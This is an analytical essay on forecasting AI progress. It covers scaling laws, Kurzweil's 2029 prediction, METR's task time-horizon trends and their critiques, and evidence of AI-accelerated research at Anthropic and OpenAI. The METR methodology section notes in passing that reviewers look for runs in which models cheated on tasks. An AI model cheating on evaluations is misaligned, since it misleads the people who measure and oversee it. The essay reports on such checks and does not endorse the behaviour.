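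Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the growth in computing power used to train AI. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that the computation per dollar from GPUs used in machine learning doubles every 2.07 years, which implies that a fixed budget buys only 1.4 times as much each year. Over a decade, growth of 4.5-fold a year multiplies computation by more than three million, compared with about 29 for 1.4-fold growth. On a log scale, falling prices account for a little over a fifth of the increase. Most of the rest came from companies spending far more and from longer training runs, which even a perfect forecast of hardware prices would have missed.

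### What scaling laws predict

Once computation mattered this much, researchers began to measure what it buys. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

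loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable connections and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. This raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%. The pattern looks a lot like Quiggin's weather forecasts, where steady gains need exponentially more computation.

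The formula has no term for algebra or programming, so we can't use it to predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 will be able to do that a model with a loss of 1.94 could not. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 35%. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden new ability, even if accuracy on each step had improved gradually. Researchers have argued since 2022 over how many of the abilities that seem to "emerge" in large models can be explained this way.

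To forecast an ability, researchers have to measure that ability, as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) illustrates. The company's researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. They also predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems. But they noted that other abilities were harder to forecast. On one test of reasoning about past decisions, models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

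### How much of the progress was computing?

Hardware curves also leave out improvements in algorithms. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cautions that software advances often bring large gains that its figures don't include. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the effects of better algorithms and more computation using models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But they attributed most of the improvement, between 60% and 95%, to models using more computation.

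A later study makes such a split look less meaningful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an implied 22,000-fold efficiency gain over those years to specific inventions. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time explained less than a tenfold gain, and other work added less than another tenfold. Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows as models get larger. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

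If an algorithm's value depends on how much computation people use with it, progress can't be divided into fixed shares for algorithms and computation. The transformer would have been much less useful on the hardware of 2005, and without it people would have gotten less out of the hardware of 2023. Both studies also concern a model's initial training on text, so they provide little evidence about later gains from training models to reason through problems by trial and error, or from giving them more time to work on an answer.

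### The 2029 forecast in 2026

With three years left, Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible than most of his critics expected. AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject, complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when people chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, told to act like a particular kind of person, they picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

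The rules of Kurzweil's bet are stricter. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, which gives them far more time to notice something odd. A program now seems likely to win by 2029. But Kurzweil's broader claim that machines will match human intelligence by then is less certain, because fluent conversation is only one part of intelligence, and current systems still fail unpredictably on tasks that people find easy.

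Expert opinion has moved towards Kurzweil's. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively forecast a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Kurzweil's date is still on the early side of the 2023 forecast, but no longer far outside it.

Kurzweil kept his forecast for human-level AI at 2029 even as his estimates of when brain-scale hardware would become affordable changed. He expected that hardware by 2019 in his 1999 book and by 2023 in a 2001 essay. In 2005 he put it at 2025, or about 2020 with shortcuts. Because the forecast hardly changed with these estimates, its success would be only weak evidence that the calculation behind it was sound.

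Kurzweil's latest figures give a later date. The best 2023 hardware on his chart performs 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 1/74 of his 2005 estimate for the brain. At one doubling every sixteen months, the gap closes in about 2031, and another decade for software gives 2041. Switching to specialised chips can't bring this forward much, because the 2023 record was already set by a specialised Google chip. A defender of Kurzweil could get 2029 by using the lowest brain estimate, 10^14, which $1,000 already bought by 2023, and allowing six years for software instead of ten. But the defender would be choosing those inputs after seeing how AI developed.

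Kurzweil was right about the broader point that computing power would make neural networks practical, long after their inventors had reached the limits of their hardware. This was a good reason to expect human-level AI within decades in 2008, when Aaronson was thinking of centuries, but it gave little basis for preferring 2029 to 2020 or 2045.

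## Are today's curves of AI capability more reliable?

Kurzweil had to infer what machines would do from the price of hardware, because nobody had a long record of what AI systems could do. Researchers now measure AI capabilities directly and plot them over time. The best-known curve, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

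### Timing people, then testing models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, METR counts it as a one-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

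An AI model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. Here the S-curve runs downhill, from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β × log₂(h/t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the model's task time horizon.

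The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope, β, of about 0.41. The curve predicts a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on one that takes a person 40 hours. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model had succeeded 55% of the time, instead of 50%, on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 50% horizon would be about 40% longer.

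Finally, METR puts each model on a semi-log plot as one point, showing its horizon against its release date.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Their chance of success also varies widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to a project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

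### Three slopes in twenty months

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimates are much faster.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 35-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 330-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |

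The table's estimates cover different years and use different tasks, so they don't by themselves show that progress is speeding up steadily. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. So about half of the drop from seven months to 4.3 months came from leaving out the early years, and the other half from changing the tasks. The new tasks cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

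Growth is faster when measured from a later starting point. On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, which Kurzweil's computing chart once showed too. METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but its data ended in March 2025. METR does not use a logistic fit because data from the early part of an S-curve cannot show where it will level off.

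METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Over three years, growth would be 1,200-fold at the short end of that range and 110-fold at the long end.

The November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who changed the tasks again. They added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, and others that were more open-ended, because the old set was nearly too easy to measure the best models.

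### A forecast that lasted a month

Ajeya Cotra, who studies when advanced AI will arrive and now works at METR, used the curve to make a forecast in January 2026. The record was then about five hours, by Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend to the end of the year gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought growth might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40.

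In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that she no longer found it very plausible that the horizon would double only once in the next ten months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

By itself, the 12-hour estimate was a weak reason to abandon the forecast, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

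In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a horizon of roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could then measure. Starting from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the seven-month trend would have reached 16 hours after about a year, about six months later than METR's measurement. The 4.3-month trend would have reached that level around July, which is also slightly late.

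By November, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He derived this from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, so it is less direct than a METR measurement, but it is above Cotra's January median and near the top of her range. Extrapolating the seven-month line gave too low a forecast, mainly because that line averaged the recent pace with the slower years before 2023. Extrapolating the 4.3-month line instead would have given a rise from five hours to about 35 in a year, which is within Todd's range.

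Cotra's revised guess is harder to assess, partly because she doubts that hours will remain a good unit. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but they can divide a project that would take one person months into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents learn to divide projects this way, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable improvement in what the model can do on any single piece. Cotra expects some of this, though she thinks dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

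### How good are the measurements?

Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the other times were estimates. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR researcher David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

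Errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks affect the growth rate of METR's time horizons less than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

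On a log scale, overstating every human time by the same factor raises the line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, overstating by a factor of 2.3 shifts the line by a little over four months. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler points out one such error that the public data can't rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

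A deeper problem is that a doubling in human time may not add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

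Models' time horizons grew faster after they crossed the flat stretch, so that stretch probably doesn't explain their rapid progress. In Lee's list, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, so the horizon doubled about every six months across the easy part of the scale. Over the next fourteen months, from o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was under five months. The uneven scale seems to have hidden some of the acceleration.

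Other critics object to the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR used a small, biased sample of people and contrived problems. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalise a mistake. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", a set of features that make real work harder, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

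METR has been open about this weakness, and its follow-up work found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. These trends answer Witkin's point about growth better than his point about usefulness. If performance on messy work lags by a constant factor, the curve has the right slope but predicts too early a date for when AI can do that work.

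### One index from many tests

A task horizon is a single measure from a single organisation, so forecasters also use an index that pools many tests. Ordinary benchmarks wear out quickly. A poor model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good model and an excellent one both score 100%, and most models spend only a short time in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore developed a way to join benchmarks into one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

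score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a is 1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 3. A model with ability 0 scores 50% on the easier benchmark and 5% on the harder one. A model with ability 3 scores 95% and 50%, and a model with ability 6 scores almost 100% and 95%. The middle model's results link the two benchmarks, so researchers can place all three models on one scale even if nobody ran the weakest model on the harder benchmark.

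The index has no natural unit. Dollars and hours exist independently of any statistical model, but the size of a point on the index depends on the logistic formula used to define it. Another formula could rank the AI models in the same order while stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom, which would turn a straight trend into a curved one. Claims that progress on the index has sped up therefore depend on the choice of formula.

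In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had already tested, so an estimate such as Todd's assumes that it also holds for newer and stronger models.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The index matters most for the claim that AI now accelerates its own development. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio on AECI was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would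 not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts AI's share at around 80%, though this estimate is also very uncertain. Staff said that AI mostly assisted people instead of working alone. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's.

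Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought the public report was "missing too much", and Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence.

The public part of the data can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public data came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR itself notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the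 earlier period, which would make the later period look faster.

Progress seems to have quickened outside Anthropic, at least in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a test of coding without external tools, a skill recent training has not focused on, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

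### Where work is harder to check

METR's November update tested some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on such skills, because a good choice of direction may take months to show results and no program can confirm that it is correct when it is made.

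In OpenAI's records of its own research, AI agents' success rates varied widely by task. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses these records, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's curve badly misleads people about real work. He finds that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap of only up to tenfold, because people who know a project work faster than METR's paid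 testers. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark curves implied, so the gap is widening.

A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it equals about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. Naam's stronger claim is therefore that AI is improving more slowly at real work, and whether that holds depends on the success rate one chooses. The lower half of the following table applies METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's published figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

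| OpenAI research tasks, 2026 | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation is rough, especially for 80%, which is far outside the success rates in the data. But it explains how Naam could find very slow growth in records that show agents improving quickly. The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success but hardly moved at 80%. The agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a good share of short ones, as you would expect if some failures come from vague requests or missing context and have little to do with a task's length.

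Benchmarks show somewhat faster progress for the same company. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by an average of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's estimate. At five points per doubling, OpenAI's figure means a doubling every 3.7 months. If 50% success is the standard, performance on real work at OpenAI is therefore far below benchmark performance and is growing moderately more slowly.

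Usage records have their own bias, which OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve. Success rates will rise more slowly than ability if researchers delegate harder tasks, and faster if they learn to delegate only what agents do well. METR's fixed tasks avoid this bias but are less realistic.

An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it should give more weight to Naam's 80% figure, and might want 99%. Someone who can easily check results, or run ten attempts and keep the best, can get a lot from a system that succeeds half the time. The curve alone doesn't show which situation a given job is in.

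### A short record and a changing cause

METR's series covers about seven years, and the period of faster growth lasts less than four. The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic covers one year, and OpenAI's usage records cover ten months. By contrast, Farmer and Lafond had 38 yearly cost figures for the transistor and 79 for milk. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law held for more than 50 years.

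The AI horizon doubled 11 times between GPT-3.5, which managed tasks of about 30 seconds, and Mythos Preview, at 16 hours. Solar modules, by Gapminder's prices, halved in cost only about seven times between 1980 and 2021. But the solar record is stronger evidence of a durable trend, because it continued through oil shocks, recessions and several changes in who made the panels, while the AI trend has run almost entirely during an investment boom.

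In the random-walk formula for cost forecasts, errors in the slope matter as much as future shocks once the forecast covers as many years as the data. That point is less than four years away for METR's trend since 2023 and one year away for the faster pace at Anthropic. But growth is so fast that a threefold error in a model's time horizon equals less than six months of growth at the latest rate.

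That calculation assumes that the cause of the trend stays the same, but it has already changed. Since late 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning to the initial training on text. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, argues that this explains the faster pace, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers can multiply their spending on it many times over only while it is a small part of the budget. METR's figures did not show a slowdown by November 2026, but the post's forecast also covers 2027.

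Over the same months, METR found that AI itself was becoming a cause of progress. This has the opposite effect, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Strong enough feedback would make growth hyperbolic, as in Kremer's equations, but the speedup may be only temporary if good ideas get harder to find or experiments need too much computing power. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

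Both arguments concern the cause of the trend, and we can't tell from the plotted points which is right. The brief plunge in DNA sequencing costs shows that the latest slope can mislead, and Cotra's forecast shows that the long-run average can too. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. It grows 3.3-fold if the doubling time returns to seven months, and about 100-fold if faster research cuts it to 1.8 months. Over three years, the slow case gives 35-fold growth and the fast case about a million-fold. Starting from 16 hours, the slow case leads to tasks that would take one person 14 weeks of full-time work. The fast case leads to tasks of some 8,000 working years, too long for METR to time a person doing them.
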